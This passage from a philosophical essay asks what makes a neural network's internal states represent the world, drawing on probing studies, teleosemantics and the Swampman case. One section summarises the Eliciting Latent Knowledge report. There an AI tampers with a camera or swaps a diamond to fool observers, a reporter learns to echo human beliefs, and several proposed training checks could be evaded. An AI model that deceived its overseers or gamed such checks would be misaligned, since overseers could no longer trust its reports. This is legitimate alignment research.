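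In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that requiring two things to share a structure rules out almost nothing. He was answering Russell, who had argued that all we can know of the physical world beyond our perceptions is its structure. Suppose we pair six coffee cups with six shelves in any way we like, and say that one cup "precedes" another if and only if its shelf comes just before the other's. The pairing preserves this relation because we defined the relation to make it so. We can make the cups correspond to the first six presidents of the United States in the same way. So if we say only that some relation-preserving map exists between a network's activations and the world, we are saying little more than that the network has enough different states.

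The usual answer is to count only relations that hold independently of the pairing. The order of the numbers in memory passes this test because the robot's arithmetic circuits respond to that order, but "precedes" among coffee cups fails. The test rules out most of the pairings Newman's method allows, but not all of them, since the numbers 1 to 6 also match the floors of a six-storey building and the days from Monday to Saturday.

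Frank Jackson, in *Representation, Truth, Realism*, accepts that "representation is cheap" and concludes that correctness is always relative to a mapping. A state represents correctly relative to a mapping if the mapping assigns it a way things might be, and things are that way. A barometer reading can represent the air pressure, the coming weather or the barometer's internal state, and none of these is the only right interpretation. If a bus company printed a false map of the London Underground to put tourists off the trains, the map would be incorrect relative to the mapping that travelers use. We would just call it incorrect, because everyone knows which mapping is meant.

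With beliefs, we can't leave out the mapping so easily. Brain states vary with the temperature around them, so relative to one mapping, your belief that snow is white represents how warm the room is. That doesn't make the belief false on a cold day, because a different mapping determines what it represents as a belief. Jackson allows that what a state is designed for and how it leads its owner to act may determine which mapping this is. Without something like that, we can only say that the backwards sensor is right relative to one mapping and wrong relative to another.

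Experiments on trained networks can at least guard against pairings of Newman's sort. A researcher can match anything to anything by making up the pairing after seeing all the answers. Fitting a simple mapping to half of the cases and then using it to predict the other half prevents this.

### The Othello board

The Othello network that Chalmers describes comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an eight-layer network on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of the squares where players had placed discs, and the network received neither the rules nor any picture of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal in 93.29 percent of cases before training and 0.01 percent after. Memorizing games can't explain this. When the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games,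 which removes a quarter of all games, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer did far better, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, against about 26 percent on the untrained network. The trained network therefore seemed to encode the board in some complicated form.

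The complication came from the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the perspective of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes worked, and simple additions to the activations could control the network's moves. The network treats the two players alike, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. The structure was already there, but the first researchers had used a mapping that made it hard to find.

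*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the finding to seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99 percent accuracy on a test that links their features to the board without labeled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

### Places, dates and probabilities

Language models trained on ordinary text also have internal structure that matches the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights the names of places and of things with dates. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name, then fitted linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. The probes recovered both, so weighted sums of activations are enough to put places roughly where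 they belong on a map.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a follow-up on the smallest of these models, used 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. It fitted a more flexible probe to half of them and tested it on the rest. The activations lay along a curve for time and a curved surface for space. Newman's objection has little force here, because an arbitrary pairing fitted to one half of the places would fail on the other half. But a model could have picked up the layout from the ways people write about cities, and a probe alone doesn't show whether the model uses that layout.

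Other networks match what someone ought to believe about the world. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from a process with hidden states. One such process had three hidden states. Someone who knew its rules but saw only the symbols would have to keep a probability for each state and update all three after every symbol. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form an intricate fractal.

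The network's only task was to predict the next symbol. Yet when the researchers projected its activations onto a suitable plane, the same fractal appeared, and the closer the match, the better the network predicted. This is belief in the roboticist's sense. The activations match an ideal observer's conclusions, and after a misleading run of symbols, even an ideal observer will give the actual hidden state a low probability.

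### Taxi routes

In all these cases a network that predicted well also had a fitting inner structure, but good predictions alone don't show that a network has one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predicted move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

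They then trained transformers on taxi trips through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each trip listed a start, a destination and the directions taken, such as north or southwest. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

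Vafa and colleagues also compared different routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after each route, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, the model with random variations 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers forced detours on the shortest-route model by replacing 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 6 percent.

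They also tried to draw the map behind the random-walk model's routes, adding streets only when a route required them. Their map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The drawing became a well-known argument that a model can give good directions without a coherent map.

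That argument was wrong about the model in the drawing. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To test whether the map included streets, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, fed in a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3 percent.

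The model also uses the map. Beckmann and colleagues took taxis that were one move from their destination and replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the replacement, and chose it in only 8 percent of trials when they used patterns for random intersections.

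The model makes illegal turns mostly because it misrepresents its current location. It has to encode more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long trips that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can override it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The scores for matching continuations were also misleading. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the activations placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test.

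The original conclusion holds up much better for the other models. In the shortest-route model, only 12.7 percent of intersections could pass the same 90 percent test, and in the version with random variations, 17.1 percent could. Both models also represented the streets weakly, yet they nearly always found a shortest route. The models that looked most competent had the poorest maps of those compared, while the one whose reconstructed map looked absurd had a good one, so behavior alone is an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's map.

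This is a reason to be cautious about the other results in the 2024 study. GPT-4, for example, solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 when Vafa and colleagues tested whether it treated different sets of clues as equivalent when they left the same arrangements open. The low score shows that its answers were inconsistent, but not whether it had represented the seating wrongly or had failed to use a correct representation.

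### Planets and forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures fit: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

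The researchers gave the network a little further training on a new task, rather than probing its activations, and tested its predictions on cases it hadn't been shown. A network that had learned Newton's laws should learn to predict forces easily. The researchers showed it 1 percent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the remainder poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its output. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

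They found something similar in Othello. The networks they trained to output the whole board often made errors, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. They attribute this to the networks recovering just enough of the board to work out which moves are allowed. Judging by the taxi model, a network can group states by their legal moves and still have an accurate map. The taxi model's patterns for intersections with the same legal turns are similar, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell the intersections apart. The grouping even helps, because when the model mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn is usually still legal.

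In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the network's failure on the orbits to how it received its data. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't have computed the force. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers, with random noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

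What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, which are all that Newton's laws require, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network with 100 positions made better predictions, so here too the best predictor did not have the clearest representation of the forces.

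The simulated planets do move in ellipses, so this network's inner ellipse can match the world as accurately as an inner force would, and it would be too simple to call its inner model false. Each network also carries a good deal of information about both the ellipse and the force, since even the lower probe scores were 0.9. But neither the match in structure nor the amount of information settles whether a given pattern of activations is about the shape of the orbit or the pull of the sun.

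## What makes an inner state about one thing rather than another

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a new detector that recognizes crates by their shape instead of their labels. When a crate comes into view, the detector switches on an inner state, C, and the robot reaches out and grips the crate. Resemblance and shared information didn't settle what such a state is about, so we might look at its causes. On this view, C means that a crate is there because crates cause C.

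A pillar throws a crate-sized shadow onto an empty shelf. The detector switches C on and the gripper closes on air. The robot seems to have mistaken a shadow for a crate, but on the causal theory it has made no mistake. If C means whatever causes it, and shadows cause it too, then C means "there is a crate or a crate-sized shadow", which is true. If a poster of a crate also fooled the detector, that would only add a third alternative to what C means. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement made of alternatives joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. On the causal theory, Joan's belief is true because its content is "a cat or a small fox".

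Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't help us determine what the state is about, since the backwards shelf sensor carried as much as a sensor that was always right. Comparing states across networks doesn't help either. Some researchers have found that large models trained on different data arrange their inputs in similar ways, and infer that the models are approaching the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such comparisons can't show why a state has one content and not another. If both dogs and badly lit horses set off a state, finding the same pattern in a second network won't show whether the state means "dog".

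The easiest repair is to count only the usual cause, but some states are usually wrong. A smoke alarm above a toaster may react to burnt toast far more often than to fires, but its alarm still means fire. Another repair counts only what causes the state in good conditions, such as full daylight. But if we can define good conditions only as those in which nothing but crates sets off C, we have already assumed that C is about crates.

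Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Shadows set off C only because crates do, while crates would still set it off if shadows didn't. Applied to the camera, though, this test seems to wrongly imply that C is about the image. Crates set off C only because they produce a crate-shaped image, and the image would set it off even without a crate.

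### What a state is for

A heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is its function. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by function, treats false beliefs similarly. Most of its defenders hold that a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that caused them to be kept by natural selection or a similar process, such as learning. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't their function because it isn't why animals have hearts. Since a function depends on the past, a part can have a function that it now fails to perform.

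In 1986 Fred Dretske combined functions with information. He said a state indicates a condition if, given certain background conditions, the state never occurs without it. A state can't indicate something falsely, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If a detector's state C has the function of indicating crates, C misrepresents when a shadow triggers it. The account's weakness is that indication allows no exceptions. If shadows could always have fooled the detector, C never indicated crates, unless we count the absence of shadows as a background condition.

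Ruth Millikan's theory requires less reliability and gives more weight to how a system uses its states. On her account, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are consumers. Slaps only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to save beavers' lives, so a slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms. Signals also vary systematically with what they mean. A slap at another place and time means danger at that place and time, and a honeybee's dance changes in length and direction with the distance and direction of the nectar.

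In the robot with the register, the camera program is the producer and the steering program is the consumer. Millikan's theory finds the meaning of a "3" in four steps:

1. Identify what the consumer is for. The steering program is for getting the robot to the crate.
2. Look at the past occasions on which it did so, and so gave people a reason to keep it.
3. Ask how the register had to match the world on those occasions for the steering to work.
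4. Take that match as the content.

This decides several cases that information left open. If a technician swapped the camera cables yesterday, the past successes all came when "3" went with shelf 3, so today's entries are false. If the camera and steering cables have both been swapped for years, "3" means shelf 4, as it did on the account based on action. The backwards shelf sensor is wrong if the program that reads it was built for correctly wired sensors, and right if that program has long allowed for the wiring. The accurate map that sank with its ship was still about the coast, because sailors have used other maps drawn in the same way.

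### Task functions

Millikan's scheme works best when a system divides neatly into producers and consumers. A neural network may not, because its parts can interact in many ways at once. Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) does not require this division. On his account, a system has representations if its inner states correlate with the world, or share its structure, in ways that explain how the system performs a task function.

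An outcome is a task function if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Second, either the system must have been deliberately designed to produce it, or something must have stabilized it, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going.

Shea's example is a robot that moves along a line. One register, *r*, varies with the robot's distance from a fixed point, and another, *t*, holds a constant number. The robot computes the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, and uses it to set its wheel speed, stopping when δ reaches zero. It therefore ends up at the same place, T, wherever it starts and even if someone pushes it off course. Suppose there is a power source at T, and reaching it has kept the robot's batteries charged. This partly explains why the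 robot is still running and still goes there, so reaching T is a task function. *r* represents the distance from the fixed point because its correlation with that distance explains how the robot gets to T. If electrical noise alters *r* and the robot stops somewhere else, *r* has misrepresented the distance, which explains why the robot didn't reach T.

The things that stabilize behavior can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centers thereby gains a task function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. An AI system could similarly gain a task function from training that rewarded an outcome its developers didn't want.

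### Functions without a history

Developers may train a chatbot to predict text, while its users want answers to factual questions. If content depends on function, we need to know which of these jobs counts. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues for defining functions by present use rather than etiology, or causal history. Under its definitions, a system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

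A component can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the plates help it do that. Similarly, a pattern of activations could have the function of carrying information about crates even if no engineer had ever found the pattern.

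The main argument for ignoring training history is that researchers who study networks usually want to predict and fix failures in the jobs people now give them, and those jobs may have little to do with what training rewarded. But content then depends on people outside the machine. If a lighting designer buys the robot and uses it to find crate-sized shadows, C comes to mean "shadow", and what used to be errors become successes even though nothing inside the robot has changed.

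Permanent faults are also a problem for the view that a component gets its function by contributing to the system's job. If the cameras that feed a register have been miswired since the first day, the register contributes nothing, so it would have no function. According to the abstract, a malfunctioning component fails to make its characteristic contribution. But which contribution is characteristic seems to depend on the component's past, or on other machines of the same kind.

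### What a symbol was optimized to reflect

In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski replaces biological function with optimization. In this account, a symbol means what it has been optimized to reflect accurately. Evolution, a training program or a person choosing words can do the optimizing. Demski had found the comparison of beliefs to a map incomplete. A map has meaning because people draw and read it, but if those people's beliefs are also maps, they need readers too, and so on without end. Optimization avoids this regress because it can give a symbol meaning without a reader inside the head.

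The account also explains why a chart is about the coast and not the other way around. Mutual information can't explain this, because I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X), so the coast carries as much information about the chart as the chart does about the coast. But when the two disagree, a sailor changes the chart. If our robot instead moved crates until they matched its register, the register would work as an order rather than a record.

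A rival view holds that a set of beliefs is about whatever it fits best. Demski's counterexample is a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes it is London. The person's detailed mental map of the surrounding streets may be entirely wrong. Even if it fits London much better, it is a false map of the person's surroundings rather than a true map of London. A defender of best fit could answer that years of accurate beliefs tie the map to the right place. Demski doubts that this always works, and dislikes making the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. For example, if someone writes a love letter on a map, the letter shouldn't affect what the map's symbols mean.

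Lies are harder to explain on Demski's account, because a liar who says that the sun is green hasn't optimized the sentence to be accurate. Demski answers that the community as a whole works to keep its words accurate by discouraging lies and correcting misuse.

Demski explains accuracy as high mutual information that can be decoded through an intended correspondence. A mapmaker's conventions supply that correspondence for a map, but nobody chose one for the activations of a trained network. For a network, the account seems to need something like Millikan's consumer, the system that uses the representation, to determine the correspondence.

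### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together, by chance, as an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk with Davidson's friends, and they would notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics his inner states have no content. On these theories, when he tells a friend that there is a chair in the room, he has no belief that could be true or false. Many people find this hard to accept.

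Millikan and another defender of teleosemantics, Karen Neander, reply that the intuition is mistaken. If water is H2O, there could never have been water without H2O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. A Swampman with beliefs may likewise be imaginable but impossible. David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible exception doesn't refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection to Papineau that if beliefs could exist without a history of selection, the theory hasn't reduced them to anything historical.

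Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states have no content when he first appears, but thinks they can acquire it later. He imagines two monkeys that appear by chance in a swamp. One grasps the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea argues that when the monkeys first appear, nothing makes one's reaching correct and the other's incorrect. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, its way of reaching has helped to keep it alive, and from then on its reaching can succeed or fail. Shea's view is easier to believe than the view that a creature without ancestors would lack beliefs even after a lifetime of learning.

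In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers calling a thing optimized, regardless of its history, if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts would then have meaning, but so would atoms of gas that happened to spell "1+1=2" for an instant. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the essay, thinks we can attribute meaning to the thoughts but not the gas, because Swampman has parts that produce inner states and parts that use them. Demski leaves the choice open and doubts that it matters much for AI safety.

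Landau and Keren find the Swampman case relevant to AI because language models didn't evolve. But training gives a language model a history that Swampman lacks. A copied model has a history too, because somebody copied it from a trained one, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson only by coincidence. Shea's version of the theory can therefore apply to trained models even if Swampman remains a problem for it.

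### Fly, black dot or food?

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are often flies. The state of its visual system just before it strikes could mean that there is a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. Evolution doesn't obviously favor any of these readings, since frogs that caught small, dark, moving things often caught flies and got fed. But a frog that snaps at a moving, inedible pellet has made a mistake on the first two readings and not on the third.

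Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates the question of how far along the causal chain the thing a state represents lies from the question of which of that thing's properties the state represents. His example is the dragonfly, which catches its prey in about 95 percent of attempts with the help of neurons that respond to small moving targets. In Millikan's theory, the first question is settled by the consumer, the system that uses the state. Dragonflies feed on prey and not on patterns of light on the retina, so the state is about the prey. But the prey was also small, nutritious and free of poison, and each of these properties helps explain why catching it was useful. Artiga concludes that Millikan's theory doesn't determine which property the state represents.

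Millikan says the frog's state means "food", because striking helped frogs by getting them food. Critics object that striking at infected flies, or at flies with a crow nearby, didn't help frogs, so the content ought to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries that information, so the visual system can't have had the function of indicating it.

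Neander uses a similar point to argue against the view that the frog's visual state represents food. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutrition, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. Evolution selected it for responding to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what the state represents. Neander excludes the light on the retina because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around.

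Her theory also gives a different result for the robot. The detector responds to a crate-like outline, which the shadow has. C may therefore be correct about the shadow, and the error would be in the program that sends the gripper toward every such outline. On Millikan's theory, C is still incorrect, because the gripper needs a crate.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to make Millikan's answer look implausible. Kimus enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spread only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means something like "fewer snorfs this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, and Shea agrees if kimus are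 simple enough. The same question arises for a detector trained in a warehouse where every crate has red tape on it, since its state might mean "crate" or only "red tape".

Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that live in sediment with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so steer them down into the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they can swim up toward oxygen and die. The magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Adding a second sense, such as one for light, wouldn't settle what the state is about, because it could then mean "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske suggested that a state is definitely about the distant thing only if the system can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of signals could be the content. A robot that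 learned to find crates by camera, then by weight, then by sound might qualify. But this requirement would also mean that innate states can't misrepresent, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it.

Shea thinks we should expect some uncertainty of content. A system as simple as the frog's has nothing in it that could distinguish flying insects from flying food. In a system with more parts, the contents of the parts have to make sense together, which rules out more readings.

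### The diamond in the vault

Whether an AI's inner state is about the crate or the camera image matters in practice when people rely on the AI to tell them what is going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in video from the vault's camera and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. The AI looks for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must take account of the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond.

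So the owner adds a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's inner states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases in which they can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds the states that stand for the diamond's location and puts them into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would conclude, and gives that answer.

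Both reporters give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. They differ only when a theft is too clever for people to detect, in which case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people make any mistakes in the training cases, training favors the simulator because it copies those mistakes.

The content of the reporter's "yes" depends on whether we go by its training history or its present use. Training kept whatever matched people's answers, and tracking the diamond helped only because those answers tracked it. If we extend Neander's test of means and ends to this case, "yes" is about what people would conclude. But the owner uses the reporter to find out about the diamond, so if its function comes from deployment, "yes" is about the diamond and is false after an undetected theft. The second verdict suits the owner better, but accepting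 it doesn't make a reporter that simulates people's answers translate the AI's inner states instead.

Christiano and colleagues first try to fix this with better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the answers. The reporter could no longer succeed by simulating an ordinary observer, but it could simulate one who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That observer would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might pick up regularities in training faster than any assistant could explain them.

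They then consider penalizing features that a human simulator is likely to have:

| Penalize reporters that | Why this might favor the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| are complex | A translator needs a dictionary, but a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | For a large enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model |
| compute for a long time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be cheaper to simulate than a huge predictor is to read |
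| depend on the predictor's final steps | A translator needn't wait for the finished video | A reporter can answer "yes" once it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe |
| work with many predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator can memorize a simple predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| give answers that clash across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A reporter can learn to look consistent |

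These are worst-case objections, and a method that fails in some imaginable case might still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues think that limiting computing time and checking for consistency might together give the translator a decisive advantage.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond in place and one with the diamond stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers would reward reporters whose answers differ depending on what is really happening. But a reporter could earn this reward without giving the right answers, for example by letting its answers vary with the temperature of the vault.

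### When the concepts change

A translator can work only if the predictor has states that correspond to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues point out that the most predictive model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. Peter de Blanc described a related problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. An ontology is what exists according to a theory, and an agent whose goals refer to diamonds faces a crisis if it adopts a new theory that doesn't include them.

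Sometimes the translation is easy. Suppose the old model had a single entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The new model instead records what is at each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space. A program can go through the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the old values covers that point. If the new model contains only atoms, the program also has to recognize which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. If it contains only fields, the translation is more complicated still.

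Functional theories give a reason to think the old beliefs were already about diamonds. In these theories, a state's content depends on what the state was for, so a system can have beliefs about a thing without having a correct theory of it. On a widely held view, people who knew no chemistry still referred to H2O when they talked about water. Similarly, an AI that once treated diamonds as solid lumps could have had true beliefs about where the diamond was.

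A new theory may also draw distinctions that the old beliefs didn't. Suppose our robot has only ever handled wooden crates, and its new catalog separates crates from plastic bins. The robot's history may not determine whether C meant "crate" or "container", so there may be no fact about which new category C belongs to.

Whether the new states are still about the same things depends partly on what keeps them tied to those things. Demski equates teleosemantics with reference maintenance, which *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* explains through mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. If such mechanisms work to keep a state tied to one thing, the state is about that thing, and losing track of it counts as a fault. A robot that switched from shelf numbers to coordinates, and corrected its new entries whenever it failed to find the crate, would still have entries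 about the crate. Training a model only to predict video doesn't correct its states about diamonds in this way, because a good fake diamond produces the same video.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that people who could examine the new model might recognize the right correspondence once they found it. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe. Connecting the code to everyday objects might take years, but the right connection could then "click into place". They have no general procedure for recognizing it, and a search for connections that merely look right to people could produce the human simulator again. They worry less about a model that changes neatly from solid bodies to atoms than about one whose parts match no human concept. Such a model might predict every camera image correctly even if no short rule could turn its states into an answer about the diamond.

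## Whether a language model's states are about words, human opinion or the world

The reporter in the diamond vault might describe the diamond, or only what people would conclude about it. A language model's states raise the same doubt, and because the model learns from text, they might also be only about text. Suppose a model learns from thousands of passages that call Sydney the capital of Australia, and forms an inner state that makes it answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital. If the state is about text, its content is that "Sydney" usually follows such a question, which is true. If it is about human opinion, its content is that people take Sydney to be the capital, which is true of the people who wrote those passages. The state is false only if it is about Australia, because the capital is Canberra.

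The answer also affects what counts as an improvement. More training on the same kind of text would make the model more confident in "Sydney", which is progress if the state is about text but entrenches a mistake if it is about Australia. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while, so the text doesn't change. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write.

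### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Their argument has three premises:

1. The training data contain only linguistic form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information for a system to learn that relation.

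They write the relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to convey with it. Understanding e means getting from e to i, for example from "Open the window!" to a wish about an actual window.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns from the patterns in the messages to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make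 a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to any object. Bender and Koller conclude that A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's messages all along.

When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Newer models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. This counts against the prediction that the octopus would be found out, although today's chatbots have also had training that the octopus lacks. But it doesn't settle whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus that A might never catch. If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only model can learn that "Sydney" goes with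 "capital of Australia", but nothing it learns connects either expression with a place.

### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more radical conclusion from two premises. One is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural.

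Their other premise is that language models have no such intentions. On their view, an intention need not be elaborate or conscious. Sita intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". They argue that a model has no concept that could explain its words in this way. If so, the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is neither true nor false when a model produces it. Readers give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Readers can still learn from a model this way, much as they could learn from a message that ants had accidentally traced in the sand.

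Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have concepts, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sports. But the model's layers then adjust those numbers to the context, so it may well have different states for the two kinds of bat, and those states may explain how it then uses the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that it has no way to detect which kind of data it is getting. But nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike too, so this can't by itself show that a system's states lack content.

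Their best reason is that a model that has learned only to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about how tokens go together. The state behind "Sydney" would then be a true belief about text.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

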